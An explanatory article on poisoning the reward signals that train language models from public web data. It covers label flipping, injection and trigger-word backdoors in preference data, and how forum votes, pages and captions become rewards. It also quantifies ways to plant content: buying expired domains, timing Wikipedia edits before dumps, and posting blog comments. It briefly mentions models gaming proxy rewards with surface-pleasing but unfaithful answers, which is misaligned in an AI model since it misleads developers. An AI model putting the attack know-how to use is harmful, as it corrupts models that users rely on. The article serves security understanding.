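# Poisoning attacks on reward signals derived from public web data

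## What is a reward signal, and what does poisoning one mean?

A reward signal is any score that developers use in training to make some of a language model's outputs more likely than others. Poisoning a reward signal means tampering with the data used to produce that score, so that training favours behaviour the attacker wants. It is a form of data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

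Developers use reward late in the training of a language model. They first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how such a model continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model that has also been through the later stages of training, which include reward, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

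Some of the data behind the reward now comes from the public web. Votes on forum answers can stand in for human judgements, and web pages can supply questions with reference answers. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's output, has also learned from web text. Strangers can post or edit content on much of the web, so one of them might be able to influence the reward.

### From comparisons to a score

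Most people can tell which of two explanations of opportunity cost they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. A preference pair records one such judgement. It consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

The reward model turns a large pile of these judgements into a score. It is usually a language model itself, with a new last layer that puts out a single number, r, for a given prompt and response. Developers train it until its numbers agree as well as they can with the recorded choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

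P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes no probability, and a single score has no meaning on its own. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the preferred response scores lower.

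If 100 honest people compare responses A and B to the same prompt and 70 choose A, the best-fitting reward gap is the one whose sigmoid equals 0.7. That gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in A's favour. If an attacker then adds 50 comparisons that all favour B, leaving the honest ones unchanged, the count becomes 70 for A and 80 for B. The fitted gap moves to ln(70/80), or about −0.13, so B now has the higher reward.

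A poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, and it depends on which examples are counted. Here the attacker controls 50 of the 150 comparisons of A with B, so the local rate, for this one question, is a third. If the whole dataset holds a million pairs, the global rate is about 0.005%. A tiny global rate therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack is harmless. Even with a high local rate, though, the attacker may have little influence on the model as a whole, because 50 comparisons of A with B have little bearing on most of the other pairs.

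Real data is messier than 100 votes on the same two texts. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested its attack on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which a single annotator ranked each pair. The 100 votes are therefore better understood as 100 pairs of one kind, such as answers that recommend a certain product set against answers that do not. A neural network also shares its parameters across all pairs instead of fitting each gap separately. Clean examples elsewhere may therefore pull the gap back towards the value that honest votes would give, or the planted preference may spread to prompts that the attacker never touched. We cannot tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

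### From the score to the model's behaviour

The policy is the language model that developers train to earn reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to preference pairs and then use it to train the policy in a loop. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its own training data. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the policy's distance from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets its strength. Training maximises the average reward minus this penalty.

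*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known ideal solution to that problem, a policy that gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. In the worked example, if the starting model is equally likely to write A and B and β is 1, the ideal policy writes them in the ratio 70 to 30 before the attack and 70 to 80 after it. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, A is about 4,800 times as likely as B before the attack and only about a quarter as likely after it. A modest change in score can therefore, in theory, change behaviour drastically when the penalty is weak. Actual training only approximates the ideal, and the reward can strengthen B only if the policy sometimes produces something like it.

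Rafailov and colleagues then turn the solution around. If the reward determines the ideal policy, the policy also determines the reward, up to a constant that cancels when one response is compared with another. They substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula and get a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

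Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each step widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the two wrongly. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses tend to fall, with the rejected one falling further. Because DPO has no separate reward model, there is one fewer stage in which an attacker's planted preference could get lost.

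Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model, introduced the term for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For code, a set of tests checks the response instead. Flattering prose does not change the result of such a check, but if the reference answer were wrongly recorded as 87, training would reward that mistake.

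### Kinds of poisoning

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the two standard attacks on preference data. Label flipping reverses which response is marked as preferred and leaves the dataset the same size. Injection adds new examples that the attacker has written. Flipping takes fewer changes. To overturn a 70 to 30 majority for response A over response B, an attacker must inject 41 new comparisons favoring B but flip only 21 existing ones, because each flip moves a comparison from A to B.

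Label flipping is an old idea in the study of classifiers, where it changes the category of a single item. In preference data, it reverses which of two texts is marked as better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that this makes it a different mathematical problem. On a forum, casting enough fake votes to reverse the ranking of two existing answers would be label flipping, and adding new posts would be injection. This is an inference from the definitions, since these experiments edited datasets rather than forums.

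A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which is a chosen word or context. Rando and Tramèr had a simulated annotator add a secret word to harmful prompts and mark the more harmful answer as preferred. To fit this data, the reward model has to favour harmful answers when the word appears and harmless ones otherwise. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. If nobody else uses the word, the attacker controls every example that contains it, so the local poisoning rate is 100% however large the dataset is.

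*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "label flipping" when the attacker edits both the prompt and the label. The narrower sense, in which only the label changes, is more useful for web data because someone who can only vote cannot insert a trigger.

Poisoning is different from honest error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes adversarial flips from the random noise that annotation mistakes and a shortage of experts leave in preference data. The distinction matters because an attacker can concentrate wrong labels on chosen comparisons. In the worked example, the attacker puts all 50 wrong labels among the 100 comparisons of A with B. If they were scattered at random over the million pairs, the expected number among those 100 would be 0.005.

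### Attacks and failures that resemble poisoning

In NIST's terms, a jailbreak is an attack in which a user prompts a finished model in a way that gets around its restrictions. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas poisoning happens earlier and changes them for every user. Poisoning can also enable a jailbreak. The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr planted works as a jailbreak that takes no skill, because adding the trigger to any prompt unlocks harmful answers.

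Models also game rewards that nobody has poisoned. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and a model optimised hard against it learns behaviour that scores well without serving the real aim. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models by the Qwen team at Alibaba, gives the example of high scores for answers that look good on the surface but are unfaithful. Outsiders can find this hard to tell from poisoning, because in both cases the model favours something its developers did not want. The difference lies in the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

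Reward poisoning is most easily confused with planting a page for a chatbot to read while it answers a question. NIST classes that as indirect prompt injection, an attack by someone who controls a document or web page that the model takes in at run time. The terms add to the confusion because NIST also puts "knowledge base poisoning" under this heading, which means planting documents in the store that a chatbot searches before it replies. The effect of these attacks ends when the document is removed. Once a model has been trained on a poisoned reward signal, the effect stays in its parameters even after the page is gone. The same page could in principle have both effects if a developer's crawler also collected it for training, but a chatbot repeating a planted page is no evidence that the page changed a reward signal.

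### What has to go right for the attacker

An outsider's attack through the web succeeds only if four things happen. The attacker has to plant content, such as posts, votes or whole pages. A developer has to collect that content and keep it through every round of filtering and sampling. The content that remains has to outweigh the honest data on the same point enough to change the reward. The changed reward then has to change the policy.

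The collection step is easy to overlook, but it can keep fake votes out of the training data. Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from votes on Reddit, Quora and StackExchange and compared the results. StackExchange performed best, so they used it alone for their main run of about 15 million pairs. That choice would have excluded any fake votes on Reddit from the run, even if nobody had noticed them. They also drew only two responses at random from each StackExchange post, so any given answer in a thread of ten had a one in five chance of being included.

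A changed reward may also fail to change the policy. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning about 0.5% of the preference data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the policy took around 5%. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the reward model alone had no meaningful effect on the final policy, but the attack worked when combined with poison from an earlier training stage that had also looked harmless by itself. A failed attack on one stage therefore does not prove that the whole process is safe.

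Most studies test only one or two of the four conditions. Rando and Tramèr assume that the attacker is already an annotator, Yang and colleagues that the attacker can already change labels, and Sanderson and colleagues that the attacker can replace a share of the dataset. These studies test the effects on the reward and the policy, but not whether an attacker could plant the data or whether developers would collect it. NIST says poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but it also warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. For reward data, the difficulty depends largely on how much of it developers collect from places where strangers can write.

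## How does public web content become a reward?

Developers turn web content into reward in two main ways. They can train a reward model on it and use that model to score responses to any prompt, or they can take a reference answer from a page and use it to check responses to one question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of reward methods, makes the same distinction between a reusable evaluator and a target attached to a single task. An attacker who plants a preference in a reward model can change scores on prompts they never thought of. A false reference answer rewards a mistake on one question, although the policy may generalise from that mistake.

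### Forum votes

A forum with voting already holds something close to preference pairs, since it records how many readers liked each of several answers to a question. In 2021 a team at Anthropic used such data for what it called preference model pretraining, a stage between ordinary pretraining and the final training of the reward model. In this stage the model trained on millions of comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. It then trained on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task at hand. The extra stage helped most when those later comparisons were scarce. With 500 of them, it clearly improved models above roughly a billion parameters. The gain was smaller with 5,000.

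Wikipedia articles have no votes, so the team used edits that reverted suspected vandalism and treated the restored text as the better version. This implies that anyone who can edit Wikipedia can write both the text and the label used by this method, because a revert counts as a judgement about which version is better.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments from 18 communities. Because early comments have longer to collect votes, the dataset labels one comment as better than another only if it was posted later and still had the higher score. An outsider could therefore influence these labels by choosing when to post as well as by voting.

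WorldPM, the Qwen project by Wang and colleagues, is much larger. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. Suppose one answer has 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes, and another has 8 upvotes and the asker's acceptance. The scores are 10 and 9, so the first answer becomes the preferred one. The label records only which answer scored higher, and pairs with a lead of one or two votes trained the model about as well as pairs with a wide lead. A pair needs two answers with different scores, so most StackExchange posts drop out because they have only one reply. An outsider can write answers, vote on them and, if they posted the question, choose which one to accept.

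Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange after comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the StackExchange version scored 84.4%, the Reddit version 77.0% and the Quora version 69.0%. The StackExchange version also came first on the other four benchmarks, and on two of the five it beat ArmoRM, an existing open reward model used as a reference. Wang and colleagues noticed that StackExchange has few very short replies and suspect that its strict moderation removes them.

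A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, almost as high as the model trained on the whole site. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences transfer between subjects. Poisoned votes on one board might therefore affect scores on unrelated topics, but this is only an inference. A narrow planted preference might transfer less than the preferences in honest votes, which reflect a broad sense of what a good answer looks like.

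The main run trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. More data made the models steadily better at spotting off-topic answers and answers with planted errors. The largest model improved on every test with definite right answers, while the smallest improved on none. Tests of subjective taste showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because training gradually reduced the preference for long answers, which some of the human and AI judges still liked.

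They also tested WorldPM in Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline by training two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM and the other without it. They then used each reward model to train a policy, QwQ-32B. The policy trained with the WorldPM version did better on all five in-house tests. Its coding score rose from 56.6 to 64.5, creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1, and instruction following from 61.2 to 66.2. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller, such as 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard, where an AI grader compares answers to difficult prompts.

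Forum votes thus affected a policy in a working company pipeline, at least in an experiment. The effect was indirect, since the in-house data came afterwards and could have overwritten a planted preference. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this would happen. The paper also doesn't establish that any released Qwen model used WorldPM.

### Text that serves as its own label

Web text can also be used to train a reward model without votes. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on raw web text about mathematics. They cut each passage in two and used the first part as the prompt. The real continuation was the preferred response, and continuations of other passages in the same training batch were the rejected ones. They used the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, with an added penalty that keeps the scores from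 growing very large.

In a batch of 32 passages, each real continuation is compared with 31 wrong ones, which gives 992 comparisons without any human judgement. After training on only 11 million tokens (word fragments), the best configuration gained 7.7 points on average on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark. It gained 16.1 points on the mathematics part and, although the training text was about mathematics, 5.4 on the safety part. When passages could be cut only between sentences, and not in mid-sentence, the average gain fell to 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to easier comparisons, because fewer of the wrong continuations then came from the same page as the right one.

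Fan and colleagues also used the resulting reward models to train policies on math problems. The policies improved substantially, and the results matched or exceeded those from strong reward models of similar size built from curated comparisons. The method is still a pilot, and its best average score on RewardBench 2 was 57.0.

An outsider who gets a page into this data has written a preferred response, because the label comes from the text itself. In a batch of 32, a planted continuation wins 31 comparisons after its own opening but loses 31 after the other openings. This suggests that a page could teach the reward model what should follow a particular kind of opening, but couldn't easily raise the planted text's score regardless of the opening.

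*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to images. Its reward model scores captions for a given picture. The original caption is the preferred response, and the rejected one is usually an altered copy. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes a caption with a blue fence. The two captions have the same length and style, so the model has to learn from the changed fact. Building 22,000 such pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core. Built on a 32-billion-parameter model, the reward model beat OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging responses about images.

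Some captions will be wrong, and Li and colleagues analyse the effect in a simplified model. If a share η of the original captions is correct, the true statement leads the false one by ln(η/(1 − η)). The lead is about 2.2 when 90% of the captions are right and 0.4 when 60% are, and it turns negative when fewer than half are. By inference, an attacker would need false captions to outnumber true ones on the fact in question, the same majority rule as in the example with responses A and B.

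Li and colleagues call these captions web captions, but they come from PixMo, a public dataset for which annotators described pictures, so outsiders probably couldn't write them. If a developer instead scraped images together with their captions, anyone who can publish a captioned picture could supply captions.

### Web pages turned into questions

RLVR needs questions with answers that a program can check, and developers are running short of them. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) makes new ones from ordinary text. A language model picks a passage with important reasoning steps, removes several sentences, and writes plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained then has to choose what fills the gap, and its reward depends only on whether it picks the original sentences.

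One example starts from a web page about computers that slow down when many file names produce the same checksum. The missing passage explains how an attacker could exploit this in a shared folder. The page's original wording is treated as the correct answer, so if it is wrong, the answer key is wrong too, unless the model that builds the question rejects the passage.

Lu and colleagues built more than 700,000 such tasks from three collections. The first contains about 600,000 question-answer pairs from the Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics forum where users post solutions. The second draws on nearly 12,000 university textbooks, and the third contains coding problems made by a language model. An outsider can post to the forum but would find it much harder to alter a published textbook. Lu and colleagues also made about 180,000 cybersecurity tasks, mostly from raw web pages. Training a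 4-billion-parameter model on these for 100 steps raised its average score on three cybersecurity benchmarks by 4.4 points.

Other projects have a language model write both the question and the reference answer. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) released 2.8 million questions in fields from physics to economics. It used them to train models on a stronger model's output and to let models improve with rewards from a separate reward model or from themselves. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned pretraining documents into 1.2 million question-answer pairs in more than nine domains, with a reward of one or zero for each response. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, has a similar aim.

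A yes-or-no reward suits short answers but not advice or essays. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, therefore produce a rubric for each question, a list of criteria with weights. They begin by removing low-quality pages and assigning each remaining page a subject and several imagined readers, such as a doctor or a family carer. A language model then writes a question, a reference answer and the rubric in one go. Another model checks the result, and about 72% of the items survive. During training, an AI grader scores each response on every criterion:

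reward = w₁ · J₁ + w₂ · J₂ + … + wₙ · Jₙ

Here J is the grader's score for one criterion, between 0 and 1, and w is that criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. In a hypothetical example, a travel page about a mountain hut might be turned into a question about how to prepare for a night there. The rubric might give 5 points for bringing a sleeping bag liner and 3 for booking ahead, and deduct 4 for inventing a bus service. A response that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and does not invent a bus service earns 6.5 points.

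The finished dataset has 101,847 questions and about 1.1 million criteria, roughly 11 per question. A quarter of the criteria penalise faults. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the dataset, and it averaged 52.7 across seven benchmarks. A model trained with yes-or-no rewards averaged 48.3, and one that only continued pretraining on the same documents averaged 47.4.

The source pages come from DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs, which are large public collections of web pages and documents. By inference, an outsider can directly write only the page text, but the question, answer and rubric all derive from it. The checks in *ARES* test whether the reference answer is faithful to the page, so a false page could pass them if it is clear and well organised. About 38% of the questions concern medicine and health, travel and lifestyle, or commerce and economics, where many people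 have a financial incentive to influence what a page recommends.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based Scribes*, known as SCRIBES, use web pages for a narrower skill. Their model looks at one page of a website and writes a small program that extracts its facts, for example from a table. The program must also work on similar pages of the same site. Its reward is the average quality of the extraction over the whole group G:

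reward(p) = (1 / |G|) · Σ r(p → q), summed over every page q in G

In this formula, r(p → q) measures how well the program written for page p extracts the facts from page q. In a group of 13 pages, the page the model has seen accounts for only a thirteenth of the reward, so a program that works only on that page gets little reward.

People had labelled the facts on 192 of the training pages. To add more pages, Liu and colleagues turned to Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. They kept groups of at least 30 pages in which at least 90% contained tables, lists or similar structures. A language model extracted the facts, and they used its output in place of human labels. These labels are rough, because the best such extractor scored only about 40% on a measure that combines missing and wrong facts. To limit the effect of the errors, they trained only on pages where the model's earlier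 programs had produced nothing. Even so, the additional data raised the score of their 32-billion-parameter model from 28.1 to 33.2. They used less than 1% of a single crawl and got 1,898 examples.

SCRIBES groups pages by the start of their web address, so one site owner may control every page that contributes to a reward. Even so, the task offers an attacker little to exploit, because the model earns reward for copying out what a page contains, which doesn't teach it that the content is true. An attacker could perhaps damage the model's ability to extract content by confusing the extractor, though this too is an inference.

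### Chats, code and live pages

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known website for comparing chatbots, a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous responses and votes for one. Its operators have released some of these conversations with the votes, and developers can use them like any other preference pairs. Wang and colleagues used Arena votes only to test WorldPM. They note that the site doesn't strictly control how people vote, and they show several votes that they consider questionable. An attacker who votes on the site controls the prompt and the label but not the responses, so they can reward a behaviour only if one of the two chatbots already shows it.

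Ordinary conversations with chatbots also contain judgements, for instance when a user complains about an answer. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on this feedback. They performed as well as conventional reward models or better, without using any pairs of answers compared by annotators. Anyone whose conversation ends up in the training data therefore helps determine the labels.

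Public code can supply tests. *No Second Run* (2026) reports on a pipeline that turned 220,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects, into tasks that a computer can run and check. More than 84% of the collected requests were converted successfully. The developers used the tasks to produce pretraining data, so the web code doesn't yet set a reward here. But the tasks could easily be used for rewards, because RLVR for code already consists of running tests. Since the pipeline creates its own tests, an outsider would influence them only through the code and its description.

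A grader can also search the web while it scores. Wang and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use retrieval (looking up documents) to reward factual accuracy. Responses that match the retrieved documents score well. If the documents come from the open web, a planted page only needs to be online when the grader searches and doesn't have to be in a stored dataset. Training on live websites gives attackers a similar opportunity. In *WebGym*, an open training environment with nearly a million tasks, an AI agent navigates real websites and a rubric determines its reward. A site's owner can change what the agent encounters from one day to the next, but whether that would change the reward depends on how the rubric and the grader use the page.

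### What laboratories disclose

AI laboratories rarely disclose what their reward data contains. Even the WorldPM paper, which is unusually open about its forum data, describes the comparisons used in the next stage only as in-house preference data. The papers in this section show that developers have tried these methods and that they work, but not how much of the reward behind a commercial chatbot comes from the web.

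Some AI developers get access to public web content through licences. Reddit announced data agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. Stack Overflow, the programming site of the StackExchange network, announced agreements with the same two companies in the same months. The agreements cover access to the sites' content, but it is unclear from the announcements whether votes will help train a reward model. A licence doesn't make the content safer by itself, because a reliable copy of what users posted would include anything from an attacker that the moderators had missed.

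Wang and colleagues write that rules and tests now supply much of the reward for mathematics and code, and that reference answers help with other tasks that have a known solution. Reward models remain indispensable where quality is a matter of taste. This is one reason to expect the balance between the routes to shift, so that votes would matter most for tone, style and recommendations, and planted pages most for facts.

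The table compares the routes. Its last column is inferred from how each method works, because these papers describe training methods and did not test attacks.

| Route | What developers collect | How it becomes a score | Known use | What an outsider can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Answers and their votes | A reward model learns to prefer the answer with more votes | Anthropic's 2021 research; a test in Qwen's internal pipeline by Wang and colleagues | Text, label and timing |
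| Wikipedia reverts | Text before and after a revert | A reward model learns to prefer the restored text | Anthropic's 2021 research | Text and label |
| Raw web text | Passages cut in two | A reward model learns to prefer the real continuation | Research by Fan and colleagues | Text, which also sets the label |
| Image captions | Captions and altered copies | A reward model learns to prefer the original | Research on images by Li and colleagues | Probably nothing in PixMo; text if developers scrape captions |
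| Pages turned into questions | Passages from forums, textbooks and web pages | A program compares the response with the reference answer | NVIDIA research by Lu and colleagues | Text, and through it the answer |
| Pages turned into rubrics | Pretraining documents | An AI grader applies weighted criteria | Research on *ARES* | Text, and through it the answer and criteria |
| Groups of similar pages | Pages from one website | A program compares extracted facts with labels from people or an AI model | Meta and Stanford research by Liu and colleagues | Text of the whole group |
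| Public chatbot comparisons | Prompts, paired responses and votes | A reward model learns from the votes | Test data for WorldPM | Prompt and label |
| Everyday chats | Conversations with user feedback | A reward model learns from the feedback | Research on *WildReward* | Prompt and feedback |
| Public code | Pull requests | Tests check the program | Pretraining data in *No Second Run*, not reward | Code and description |
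| Live web pages | Whatever is online during training | A grader looks up facts or scores an agent's actions | Factuality rewards, according to Wang and colleagues; agent training in *WebGym* | Text and timing |

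## How can an attacker get content into a web dataset?

Developers train on copies of web pages, and each copy shows a page as it was at one moment, minus anything filters removed. Researchers have measured three ways an attacker can get content into those copies. The attacker can change what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, edit a page just before a scheduled snapshot, or post comments on many ordinary pages. All the measurements come from datasets for pretraining or for image models, so any conclusion about reward data is an inference.

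### Changing a page after a dataset has listed it

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves. This is partly because the images take up so much storage (the five billion in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes) and partly because of copyright and privacy. The people who compile the list see each image on one day, but later users get whatever the same address serves months or years afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "split-view poisoning" for the attack that exploits this gap.

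The simplest way for a stranger to gain control of an address listed in a dataset is to take over its domain name. The holder of a domain name, such as example.org, rents it, and once they stop paying, somebody else can take it over. The new holder decides what every address under that domain serves, including addresses that a dataset listed years earlier. They cannot add addresses to the dataset's list or change the captions, which are part of it.

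In LAION-400M, a 2021 list of 408 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Some domains host far more listed images than others, so Carlini and colleagues ranked them by price per image. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images. The same sum would have bought control over 0.01% of COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images. Older lists were more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains.

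Domains in a dataset can expire before the dataset is released. Carlini and colleagues tested COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than 1,000 dollars. Compiling the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to expire.

Controlling a listed domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for a year, about 15 million a month. Many had nothing to do with the datasets, so the team counted downloads strictly. A single IP address had to request at least 90% of the listed images on the six domains, including at least one from each, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for listed images. By this count, LAION-400M had at least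 ten downloads a month, and CC-3M, a list from 2018, had at least 29. Over the whole study, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers' server answered every image request with an error message, so they poisoned none.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports how such an attack affected models trained on the researchers' own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, the researchers found 1,000 listed images whose captions mentioned apples and whose domains were for sale. They replaced all 1,000 with the unrelated picture and trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on the entire dataset. They did this for ten pictures, each with a different category, and it worked for six. They also put ten harmless pictures under captions that the dataset flags as unsafe. A widely used filter for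 unsafe images, which relies on a CLIP model, then rejected nine of the ten.

Each attack used only 0.00025% of the dataset. To save computing time, a single training run included all twenty attacks, for a total of about 20,000 swapped images, or 0.005% of the dataset. The poisoning rate among captions for each chosen picture was probably far higher, because the picture presumably had few genuine captions or none.

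To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain. A speculator had bought it and showed an advertisement in place of every image. They found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough because more than four million domains had at least one changed image and the team inspected only a few thousand. The result suggests that a large attack is unlikely, but the search could easily have missed a small one.

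After the team warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include checksums, which let a downloader notice that an image has changed. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had none.

### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an attacker can't count on controlling a page for long. They may not need to, because Wikipedia forbids automated crawling and developers train instead on the regular snapshots it offers, known as dumps. If a false sentence is online when the dump copies the article, it stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site five minutes later. Timing an edit to exploit this is called frontrunning poisoning.

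When Carlini and colleagues studied the dumps of English Wikipedia, a new dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several processes worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so a process that reached an article five hours into one dump would reach it about five hours into the next.

The dumps don't record exactly when each article was copied. The researchers estimated this by checking which edits had made it into the dump and which had missed it. These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict the timing of the next dump added an error of up to about half an hour in most cases. An attacker would therefore have to make the edit about an hour early to be reasonably safe, and about 32% of the edits that volunteers undo stay online for longer than an hour.

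The final estimate is stricter than that figure. For each article, the researchers knew only a window of time in which the copying must have happened. They counted a planted edit as successful only if it came before the window opened and stayed online until the window closed. In a made-up example, the window runs from 2:00 to 2:50. An edit at 1:40 has to stay online for 70 minutes to count. An edit at 2:10 counts as a failure, even though the dump may not have reached the article yet. The share of planted edits that end up in the dump is then at least

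A = average over all articles of (E × S)

where E is 1 if the edit comes before the window opens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the probability that nobody undoes the edit before the window closes. Editing earlier makes E more likely to be 1 but lowers S, because volunteers have more time to notice. With the best compromise between the two, A is 0.065, or 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure is a success rate, not the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could control. If somebody planted one edit in every article, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the dump. Carlini and colleagues say an attack on that scale is unlikely to succeed, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals. For an attacker targeting a single article, 6.5% is a cautious estimate of the average chance of success with one attempt. The chance is presumably higher for an article that few people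 watch.

The estimate has errors in both directions. The researchers picked the best timing with hindsight, which inflates the estimate because a real attacker couldn't do this, although past dumps would help predict the timing. They also assumed only one attempt per article, which lowers it. For ethical reasons, they made no edits themselves and took the reversion times from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, where they identified reversions by typical words in the editors' comments. Deliberately subtle falsehoods might stay online longer than the edits in this record, many of which were probably obvious vandalism.

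The researchers repeated the analysis for Wikipedia in 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Dumps of smaller Wikipedias finish sooner and run at a more regular pace, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied. The researchers add that blocks and rate limits also make the high rates unlikely in practice for these languages.

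### Commenting on ordinary pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public collection of text for pretraining. Almost all the rest comes from Common Crawl, the public web archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could reach this much larger part by leaving comments under blog posts and articles. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page ends in the training data:

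P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of 181,857 pages in a December 2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, a question and answer of about 38 words. They then ran the program that developers use to extract a page's main text and discard menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

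The filters remove most of what is left. Simple rules, such as those about length and repetition, let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a filter for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a filter for quality, which leaves 5.5%. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments repeatedly to get them past the filters, but this made no significant difference.

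Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. To get 250 comments into the data at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skips such pages would succeed with about 4% of comments (0.719 × 0.055) and would need to post about 6,300.

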